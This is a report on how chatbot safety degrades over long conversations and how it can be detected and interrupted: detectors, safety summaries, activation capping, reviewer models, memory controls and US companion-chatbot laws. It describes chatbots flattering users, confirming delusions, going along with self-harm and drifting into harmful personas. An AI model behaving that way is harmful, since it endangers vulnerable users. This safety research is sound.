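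Park and colleagues ran GAUGE on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which a reply's danger mostly depends on its context. They measured how often a detector gives a harmful dialogue a higher score than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GAUGE did best of the detectors at 0.67, but it still scored the safe dialogue higher in about one pair in three. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.59, and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, reached 0.51.

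The second test, MinorBench, contains requests that are politely worded but unsuitable for children. GAUGE missed 18 of 299 (6%), while Llama Guard missed 291 (97%). This looks far more impressive than the first result, but a detector that flagged everything would have missed none, and Park and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for harmless requests on this test.

False alarms are a particular worry with GAUGE. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a kind reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might get a high risk score because it contains so many sad words. They also expect GAUGE to do worse with slang and emoji, which aren't in its dictionary.

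GAUGE is also not yet a full session-level check. Earlier turns affect its scores by changing the model's probabilities, but it scores each reply separately and keeps no total across replies. Its scores could feed a running total like the one above, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A running total can't preserve a specific earlier remark that changes the meaning of a later question. In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are meant to keep that context. They are short, factual notes about earlier parts of a user's conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

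A user might write on Monday about wanting to hurt a former colleague, then ask an innocent-looking question on Thursday about the colleague's neighbourhood. ChatGPT can recognise the second request as dangerous if Monday's note is in the context.

Unlike ordinary memory, which is meant to make conversations more personal, a safety summary is meant to make the model more careful and not be used in ordinary conversations. OpenAI hasn't specified how long these summaries last, or whether users can read or correct them.

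OpenAI tested the May update, which also included new training, on difficult conversations where the risk became clear only over time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

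These are large gains, but without the starting rates they don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, which leaves four failures in ten conversations, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it can't have started above two thirds, so the older version must have failed at least a third of the time in these suicide and self-harm tests. OpenAI chose the tests to be hard, and ordinary use would produce a lower failure rate.

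In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. The company also checked the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an error can affect later conversations. If a note attributed a fictional character's threats to the novelist who wrote them, ChatGPT might treat the novelist with suspicion in later sessions, and the novelist wouldn't know why.

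### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. Take 10 million users, of whom 0.07% are in the condition that the check is meant to detect, which is OpenAI's estimate for weekly signs of possible psychosis or mania. That makes 7,000 people. If the check catches 90% of them, it finds 6,300 and misses 700. What happens to the other 9,993,000 depends on its false-alarm rate:

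| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Other people flagged | 99,930 | 9,993 |
| All people flagged | 106,230 | 16,293 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6% | 39% |

Even if false alarms fell tenfold, most alarms would still be false. Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. When Sword Health's system flagged a conversation, it was right 92% of the time, but about two thirds of the test conversations were unsafe. If only 0.07% were unsafe, about one alarm in 230 would be correct. The system would probably do better in practice, because the safe test conversations also came from mental health posts, and most real chats are easier to recognise as safe.

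Frequent checks make false alarms more likely over a session. Suppose a check runs after every message and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors were independent, a healthy user who sent 200 messages would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The real figure would be lower because errors within one conversation tend to occur together, but developers should still report false alarms per user or per session as well as per message.

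A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the true cases in the first column and only 10% of the false ones, the share of true alarms would rise from 6% to 36%, although the system would miss another 630 people. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a realistic short story about suicide.

Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, uses two checks of this kind. A fast classifier flags any user message that might indicate suicide risk or self-injury, and a slower language model confirms or rejects the flag. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in 20,000 real conversations. A separate judge model searched for sessions with signs of risk, and clinical psychologists reviewed those that the classifiers had missed. The psychologists found three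 mentions of self-injury where the user had not received crisis resources, or 0.38% of the sessions the judge flagged, and no such cases of suicide risk. This is good evidence from actual use, though several of the researchers work for Slingshot. The true number of failures could be higher, because nobody reviewed sessions that both the classifiers and the judge had missed.

Raising the alarm threshold also reduces false alarms, but it delays some real alarms and prevents others. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in October 2026, may show this effect. ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Only accounts with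 weeks of conversation on sensitive subjects triggered alerts. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

OpenAI disputes the test, telling Axios that much of it took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both explanations fit the results, since an account with weeks of history has also had time to finish linking. Repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for a few days but never used would help show which explanation is right.

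If the institute is right, the design has a serious flaw. A system should become more sensitive to faint signs as history accumulates, but it should need no history to respond to a clear statement of intent in the first message. The institute also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals its testers thought necessary. OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline information displayed to under-18s, but that increase doesn't show how many necessary referrals ChatGPT still missed.

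### Privacy

Checking a whole session requires a company to keep and process more of what people write when they are most vulnerable. The amount depends on the method: a running total is a single number, a safety summary is a few sentences that may describe a personal crisis, and a classifier like Sword Health's needs the entire conversation.

OpenAI already uses AI judges to look for faults in its models across millions of conversations, according to its Alignment Blog. The judges sometimes infer a problem from a subtle change in the user's tone. In 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. Staff also read users' prompts to improve the models, and these prompts can include sensitive personal information, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026).

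Human review of every alarm would be impractical as well as intrusive. Spending five minutes on each of the 106,230 weekly alarms in the example would take about 220 full-time reviewers. The example has 10 million users, and ChatGPT has more than a billion. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that already can't keep up.

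Monitoring could also drive away the people it is meant to protect. Areias and colleagues note that worries about anonymity and stigma keep some people from seeking care, and that many turn to chatbots because chatbots seem nonjudgmental. Someone who learns that a stranger may read their messages might stop mentioning suicide or switch to a product with no checks.

Akpinar and colleagues try to limit the intrusion by having their detectors read only the chatbot's replies. They also recommend encrypting the results, deleting them once they are no longer needed, and validating the detectors on synthetic or research data so that staff don't routinely read users' chats. Reading only the replies gives users limited privacy, because a reply often repeats what the user has just confided. It also means the detector will miss a disclosure that the chatbot ignored, which is one of the most important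 failures to catch.

Akpinar and colleagues also advise against using the detections to judge specific users or conversations. Under that restriction, a company could learn that a new model claims to be conscious twice as often as the old one and fix the new model, but it could not use the detections to step in while a particular person was in danger. Any system that interrupts a harmful session has to judge that session in some way, though the judgement can stay inside the software and expire soon afterwards.

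### Responding to an uncertain alarm

If only 6% of alarms are true, a company has to choose a response that does little harm to the users wrongly flagged by the other 94%. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, B the benefit of responding to a real case, and H the harm of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The benefit therefore has to be more than about 16 times the harm when 6% of alarms are true, but only about 1.6 times the harm when 39% are.

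The harm done by a false alarm varies widely with the response. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes responses to distress that range from showing local crisis resources to directing someone to emergency help, and it says the company may revoke the access of people it believes are planning violence. A healthy user loses a few seconds to an unnecessary hotline number, but one who wrongly loses an account may lose years of work and perhaps the only place where they felt able to talk.

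Using several thresholds, with a stronger response at each, therefore makes sense because the system can respond mildly to weak evidence early on. *SafeDream* has a grey zone below its alarm threshold, in which the system examines the conversation more closely before deciding. In the running-total example, a grey zone starting at 0.5 would have begun with the fourth message, two messages before the alarm. After an alarm, Ash monitors its own replies more strictly for up to five turns, which is probably too short for someone whose crisis has been developing for three weeks.

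Mild responses can also produce better evidence. For example, the chatbot can ask what a recurring phrase means. The running total can fall again if the answer is harmless, but if the user says the phrase means dying, the alarm is no longer uncertain.

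## What can interrupt the pattern once it is detected?

In most conversations, a chatbot should keep to the tone, role and story that it and the user have established. Once the risk in a session passes a threshold, an override puts safety ahead of that continuity, and the chatbot drops a running joke, a character or a promise if a safe reply requires it. It can keep anything that doesn't conflict with safety, including its warmth and most of what the user has told it.

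This rule is hard to enforce because the model applying it is also processing the conversation history that caused the problem. The corrections in Luthra's experiment lasted only a few turns, so an override has to stay on after the first corrected reply. A program outside the conversation would probably be better than the model at keeping it on.

Possible responses range from mild to drastic. The sequence below is a synthesis of separate proposals and existing product features, not a protocol that anyone has tested as a whole:

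1. Closer attention: the system checks each new message against the whole session, and the chatbot asks about anything ambiguous, such as a recurring phrase.
2. A corrected reply: the system gives the model an instruction or a warning signal, and the model withdraws its earlier mistakes.
3. A second model's review: a model that has taken no part in the conversation reads it and approves, rewrites or blocks the next reply.
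4. Human contact: the product connects the user with a crisis counsellor, a therapist or someone they trust.
5. A stop: the product pauses or ends the conversation and leaves a route to help on the screen.

A session doesn't have to go through every step. A user who clearly states suicidal intent in the first message needs human contact immediately, while a joke that has turned slightly morbid may call only for a question.

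### Instructions and warning signals

The simplest way to correct the next reply is to add text to the model's context. Companies already put standing instructions at the start of a conversation, but these may lose influence as it grows. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models strayed from an assigned character within a few turns, as their attention to the opening instructions declined. Periodic grounding is meant to prevent this by reminding the model during the conversation not to build on unsupported claims.

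Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, compared periodic grounding with a one-time safety instruction and with no intervention. Nine simulated users each had a 12-turn conversation under each policy, for a total of 27 conversations. Judge models scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, but by only 0.03 points compared with the one-time instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

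The pilot therefore provides no evidence that repeating the instruction helps. But a single instruction has little time to lose its effect in 12 turns, and reminders might work better in a conversation of 200. The judging was also not fully blind. Liu and colleagues removed the instructions from the transcripts, but a program could still identify the chatbot's policy from its wording 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The same wording may have influenced the judge models.

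A warning signal can also give the model information about how the user is doing. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to rate delusion-related language from 0 to 1 (the DelusionScore). They built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. Each simulated user talked to three models for 34 turns. In a second set of conversations, the model received the score of the user's latest message before every reply. The table shows the average change in score per turn.

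| Model | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama 8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen 8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

At these rates, the score would rise by about 0.2 over ten turns without the signal and fall by almost as much with the signal. Two readers also judged whether delusional language declined in each of 100 conversations, and their judgments matched the presence or absence of the signal in 88% of cases.

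It is less clear that anyone's beliefs would have changed. The classifier learned to distinguish posts in the mental health communities from posts in communities about subjects such as cooking and engineering, so a chatbot could lower the score by steering the user towards recipes, even if the user's beliefs stayed the same. Each simulated user was also a small language model imitating five old posts, and such a model may be much easier to persuade than a person with a fixed belief. A real product would be inferring something close to health information, and Shimgekar and colleagues argue that it should ask users for consent.

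Aquilina and colleagues found that the signal has to identify the right danger. They had four open models prepare for each reply in one of several ways and compared the results with no preparation. For users without a delusion, assessing the user's distress first reduced the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times the odds with no preparation. For users with a delusion, that ratio was 2.69 times as high, or 0.97, so the assessment had almost no benefit. In one example, the model correctly identified the user's distress and still went along with self-harm.

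The only preparation that clearly reduced agreement with delusions was having the model first judge whether the user held a delusional belief, then write itself a recommendation for how to reply. Writing a recommendation without that judgement had no clear effect on how often the models directed users to help. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the models could already produce a safe response but needed an explicit cue. Even with the cue, the models directed delusional users to help less often than other users.

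The cue was also unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the merely distressed ones. Both models often confirmed delusions, so a reliable cue was important for them. A separate classifier could supply it instead, as in the DelusionScore experiment. In preliminary checks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited little from any preparation because they already handled these conversations well.

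### Holding a model near its assistant character

An added instruction has to compete with everything else in the context. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed, changes the model's internal state directly. It uses the Assistant Axis, their measure of how far a model has drifted from its usual character, and prevents the model's position on that axis from falling below a set minimum:

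h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer (one stage of its calculation), v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position is 3, the difference ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the model up to 5. If its position is 7, the difference is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. The formula therefore leaves a model that is behaving normally mostly unchanged.

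Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies. They applied the cap to every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a persona to draw out harmful answers. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady. The researchers chose these settings from many by comparing results on the same prompts and tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

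Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations between the models and simulated vulnerable users that had gone badly without the cap. With the cap, Qwen discussed its own consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour, while Llama treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. These are only a few conversations, and the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

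The cap can stay on all the time, so it doesn't depend on detecting a problem first. Its main practical limit is that it requires access to the model's internals, which outside companies using a commercial API don't have. Lu and colleagues also tested it only on open models that were well behind the leading ones and didn't reason before answering. And the cap presumably wouldn't prevent a model from accepting a false premise while still sounding like a level-headed assistant.

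Practical questions can also bring a model back toward its normal behavior without such equipment. In another case study, a user had Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, Qwen's position returned to the assistant's normal range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. This suggests that a chatbot talking to a distressed person might do better to turn to practical matters, such as who could come over tonight, than to keep discussing its own nature, though nobody has tested this with people in distress.

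### Review by a model outside the conversation

A second model that took no part in a conversation can review it. The original model receives the earlier replies as its own turns, so it will most likely continue in the same manner. If a reviewer receives the same words as a transcript and is asked whether the next reply is safe, it will most likely produce an assessment instead. ChatGPT made such an assessment when Austin Gordon asked it about Adam Raine's chats.

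The reviewer has this advantage only if it reads the history. If it sees only the latest message, it will probably approve "quiet in the house", as a message filter would. If it sees only the user's side, it will miss that the chatbot has been agreeing for three weeks. Ideally, it would read the whole conversation and treat the chatbot's earlier replies as evidence of what has gone wrong.

Experiments on code and documents give some support for using a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and asked a model to find them. The F1 score combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's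 score to show a difference.

All of these scores are low, so the reviewers missed many errors, flagged many that didn't exist, or both. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. Song's fresh reviewer also saw only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it. That may help with a computer program, whose errors are all in the code, but a reply to a suicidal person can be wrong because of something they wrote days earlier.

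*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tested SHIELD, an ordinary language model instructed to check emotional conversations for five problems, including over-attachment, manipulation to keep the user talking, and encouragement of isolation. When it finds one, it issues a warning. The researchers gave 100 invented prompts to five models, and a psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable replies concerning. SHIELD caught 38 of those 64 and wrongly flagged 22 of the other 434.

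Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The calculation counts every concerning reply SHIELD caught as removed by the warning, so it measures detection, not whether a warning changes what an attached user feels or does. If false alarms continued at the same rate, a harmless conversation with 200 replies would contain about ten unnecessary warnings.

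More detailed instructions improved detection but also increased false alarms. Llama Guard 4, used as the reviewer, caught none of the concerning replies, so a model built to recognise openly dangerous content may be poorly suited to judging a relationship. Each test conversation had only one exchange, so SHIELD's results can't show how a reviewer would handle a long history, which is where outside review should help most.

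Some mental health products already run a separate model beside the chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues describe one in Ash, a risk classifier that reads the user's messages but has no access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. It can therefore display crisis resources even when the chatbot has missed the danger, but it cannot detect when the chatbot has begun to encourage the user.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed arrangement at Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. Patients can use its AI coach between appointments, and had about 350,000 conversations with it in ten months. While one model writes the coach's reply, a second independently assesses the patient's message for suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms, violence at home and other dangers. For a milder concern, the coach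 checks on the patient's safety and offers resources. For a serious one, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist.

Clinicians who reviewed conversations found that Grow Therapy's system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company adjusted the thresholds and reports fewer needless interruptions without a loss in detection. This is useful evidence that such a system can run at scale and improve with use. However, three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy and the other two have ties to it. They also don't compare its patients with people who used a different system or none.

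### Resets, summaries and length limits

Starting a new session is the most obvious way to escape a harmful history. It removes the chatbot's earlier replies from the context, so its next reply can no longer follow the example of weeks of agreement. But it also removes anything the user disclosed, such as a suicide plan from the night before.

Developers can instead remove only the older messages from what the model receives. Clinicians at Grow Therapy noticed that the coach increasingly took the patient's side in conflicts with other people as the patient's account built up over many turns. The company shortened the history available to the model, and Scult and colleagues report that this measurably reduced sycophancy. They don't say by how much, or whether the coach then missed more of what patients had told it earlier. Removing older messages is less risky if the separate safety model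 still receives them.

Starting a new chat from a summary of the old one can carry over harmful reasoning without the objections to it. In a first-person account from 2025, a user describes discussing suicide with a chatbot for several days. The chatbot challenged the user's reasoning and suggested a therapist. When the conversation reached its maximum length, the user asked for summaries and pasted them into a new chat. The new chat began to support the user's case for suicide, apparently because the summaries included the user's arguments but not the chatbot's objections. The user decided to step back after feeling pushed towards a choice that should have been their own. Nobody can check the account because the user didn't save the chats.

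Aquilina and colleagues found that when models summarised the conversation before each reply, the odds that they would direct the user to help fell to 0.61 times the usual level. The models also seemed to confirm delusions more often, though this result was less certain. Writing the summary apparently made the model restate the delusion before replying. The models still had the full conversation, so the harm came from what the summary emphasised, not from missing text.

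A safer summary would state what the user disclosed, what advice the chatbot gave, and which of its earlier replies were wrong. It would leave out the pet names and the story. OpenAI's safety summaries do part of this, but OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that they remove the old story from ordinary memory.

A limit on session length, like the one Microsoft temporarily placed on its Bing chatbot in 2023, is simple and needs no detector. But it cuts off harmless conversations as well as delusional spirals, and the user can usually open another session.

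A limit on conversation length would have to be very low to prevent most of the measured decline, because most of the decline in Salmani and Lewis's experiment came within the first six replies. But a limit of five exchanges would make the product useless for much of what people do with it. A limit of 50 would come far too late to prevent most of the decline, though it would still prevent sessions of several thousand messages, like those in Moore and colleagues' chat logs.

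### How memory can undo a reset

A new session isn't a clean start if the product's memory carries over the story from earlier conversations. Even a short stored note that a user likes to call the chatbot Juniper, as Gordon did, can restore a relationship that the reset was meant to interrupt.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models to examine how long-term memories can leak into unrelated tasks or increase agreement with a user's biases. It also includes cases where using a memory is helpful, so a model can't do well by ignoring everything stored about the user. A product that deleted all memory after an alarm would remove the user's nickname for the chatbot, but it would also lose useful information, such as the fact that the user lives with a sister who could help.

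How a product stores a claim also matters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal assistants that write their own notes for later use. Once an assistant had rewritten a user's claim as guidance for itself, the claim became harder to control, and the assistant applied it even to unrelated subjects. For example, an assistant might turn a record of a belief, "The user believes that his neighbours are watching him", into the instruction "Take the neighbours' surveillance into account when giving advice".

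*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memories "silently authoritative" because the system treats them as established knowledge in later sessions. It recommends separate controls for how a system writes, retains, retrieves and deletes memories. For a harmful conversation, this would mean that an alarm also triggers a check of the memories created since the trouble began. Otherwise, the chatbot could repeat the same delusion when the user starts a new conversation.

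### Breaks, pauses and endings

The mildest interruption is a suggestion to take a break, which ChatGPT may make after extended use. It is only a small inconvenience to a healthy user, and a night's sleep could help someone who is becoming manic. But a user who feels close to the chatbot can dismiss the message immediately, and OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how many people take the break or how they feel afterwards. A break also leaves the conversation's context unchanged, so a user who returns after an hour can continue from the same point.

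Some versions of Claude can end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a last resort, for when several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks Claude to end it. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it is uncertain whether its models have welfare that such conversations could harm. The company tells Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

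Even in other cases, the feature would do little to stop a delusional spiral. The user can start a new chat immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose important work. Someone who edits the second-to-last message keeps nearly all of the conversation.

Gordon's mother has asked a court to require an automatic ending, the opposite of Anthropic's exception for people at risk. This would have prevented many of the replies in her complaint, and a chatbot that romanticises death is worse than no chatbot. But Morrin warns that an abrupt stop may also do harm. In psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is associated with poorer outcomes, and research on crisis lines suggests that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery.

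This evidence is indirect because a chatbot isn't a therapist. The association could also arise because patients who are already doing badly are more likely to leave therapy. Morrin accepts that the evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Until someone compares different ways of disengaging, it is safer to assume that a chatbot should offer users something to replace the conversation when it ends one.

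During Grow Therapy's pause, the patient sees crisis resources, and a therapist who already knows them receives the alert and decides when to restore access. A general chatbot could similarly pause a role-play or story while continuing to talk plainly and supportively until the user reaches someone else. Too many pauses would cause problems too, because people may abandon a system they find intrusive or rigid, as Morrin warns.

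### Bringing in another person

Most chatbots that recognise a crisis give the user a helpline number and leave it to them to call. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in with the user, with no details from the chat.

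The human review should prevent many false notifications, and the short message protects the user's privacy if one gets through. But an hour is a long time in an acute crisis, so the user needs a crisis line in the meantime. The feature also covers only self-harm. Someone who believes that reality is a simulation wouldn't trigger it unless they talked about hurting themselves.

Few people may have set up Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's feature for helping users in crisis. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new ChatGPT account in September and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, the voice version at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact isn't yet available by voice and that adoption has been good, but gave no numbers.

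Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may therefore be the least willing to choose a contact. OpenAI's case for notifying a chosen contact rests on general evidence that social connection protects people from suicide. That evidence strongly supports the aim but doesn't show that the notifications achieve it.

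Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can also receive alerts, though the Youth AI Safety Institute's test raised doubts about how reliably they arrive. When a conversation suggests an imminent and credible danger to someone else, OpenAI notifies the police. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a method and a time, because people planning violence may not mention all three. This avoids missing some of those people, but makes it more likely that police will visit someone who was writing a thriller or venting about a former boss.

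Moore and colleagues raise another option to explore, in which crisis responders review flagged conversations and join them directly. They suggest it partly because they doubt that current automated interventions work well. The user wouldn't have to find a phone number, repeat the whole story or have a friend to nominate. This approach would need many trained people, though, and some users would be horrified to find a stranger in a conversation they thought was private.

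Human reviewers couldn't read every conversation. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that even motivated observers struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour, so a clinician who had to approve every reply would soon miss problems. At Grow Therapy, software chooses which conversations people read. The ones it rated as poor turned out to be poor about four times as often as the others, so a small team can focus on the conversations most likely to have problems.

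A human responder can also check whether the user has received help. When Kirgis and colleagues' simulated user reported reaching hospital, GPT-5 had only the user's word for it, but a person could have phoned the hospital to confirm.

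## What do laws and lawsuits require for long conversations?

Until recently, chatbot companies decided for themselves when to interrupt a conversation. New York law has set some minimum requirements since 5 November 2025, and California law has done so since 1 January 2026. Both laws took effect after Adam Raine and Austin Gordon died, so their families' lawsuits rely on older, more general rules about dangerous products and careless conduct.

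### The first two companion laws

The two states define a companion chatbot differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT, which people use for companionship as well as coding, seems to fit this definition.

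New York's definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, is narrower. It covers only systems that retain information from earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply to its product.

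Both laws require a crisis protocol for users of any age. Under New York's, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the company must make reasonable efforts to detect a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. California also requires such referrals, but its protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content as well. That matters in a case like Gordon's, where the chatbot allegedly wrote the lullaby. Neither law specifies how much of the conversation a detector must analyze, so a company could argue that a filter scoring one message at a time is enough.

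Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an AI companion must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. California's three-hour reminder must also suggest a break, but is required only for users the company knows are minors.

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025). California lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Such a count would include all of the hundred or more referrals that OpenAI counts in Raine's chats, regardless of what ChatGPT wrote after each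 one.

### Does a reminder every three hours help?

New York's governor presented the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. But at one exchange every two minutes, the chatbot would write about 90 replies in the three hours before the first periodic reminder. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, most of the decline in safety came within six replies. Raine allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, so even in one sitting he would have seen only one periodic reminder a day.

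The reminder's wording is also a problem. Lee, the fictional user in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, thought Anima was a machine becoming conscious, so a notice that it isn't human wouldn't contradict his belief. A reminder might still help someone who has lost track of time, but neither law requires the company to change anything in the context when the reminder appears.

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the interval between reminders to an hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. The first reminder would come sooner, but it wouldn't be any better at correcting what the chatbot has already told the user.

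### Laws that go further in 2027

Newer laws regulate more of what chatbots do between reminders. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes Washington's law and Oregon's SB 1546 as a next generation that also covers design and techniques for keeping users engaged. Oregon's law, for example, requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. California and New York have since passed laws that address memory and long sessions more directly.

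| Law | Limit or recurring notice | Can injured users sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (in force) | Notice every three hours, all users | No |
| California's SB 243 (in force) | Break reminder every three hours, known minors | Yes |
| Washington's HB 2225 (January 2027) | Reminder every hour, minors | Yes |
| New York's 2026 law (January 2027) | No fixed interval, but limits on using older personal information, minors | No |
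| California's Adam's Law (July 2027) | One hour per session and two hours a day by default, plus periodic notices, minors | Yes |

California named Adam's Law after Raine. Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that OpenAI supported it. The law sets time limits that only a parent can change, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The two-hour daily limit would have cut Raine's reported use by about half. But even one hour leaves room for about 30 exchanges at one every two minutes, more than most of the experiments needed to show a decline.

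Adam's Law turns memory off by default, but a company can enable it for users aged 16 and 17 if it has "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures. These can include controls that stop memory from reviving earlier exchanges on high-risk topics, or limits on conversations with many turns. This provision is the closest any of the laws comes to mentioning the problem of a harmful history. The law also lets these teenagers reopen a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A teenager who reaches the one-hour limit on Monday could therefore apparently continue on Tuesday with every earlier reply still in the context.

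Companies must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors. The list includes claiming to be sentient or to have a unique understanding of the child, discouraging breaks and praising excessively. It doesn't include quietly accepting a false belief, as Gemini did with Lee.

The transition may leave a six-month gap between the old reminder for minors and the new rules. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors and gives no separate date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027. The new time limits and periodic notices don't start until 1 July.

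New York's governor signed the state's newer chatbot law on 28 October 2026, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers almost any general chatbot and applies "at any point" during an interaction with a minor, including hundreds of turns into a conversation. It bans flattery, sycophancy, and responses that put engagement ahead of safety guardrails. It also bans using information about a minor's health or personal life that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

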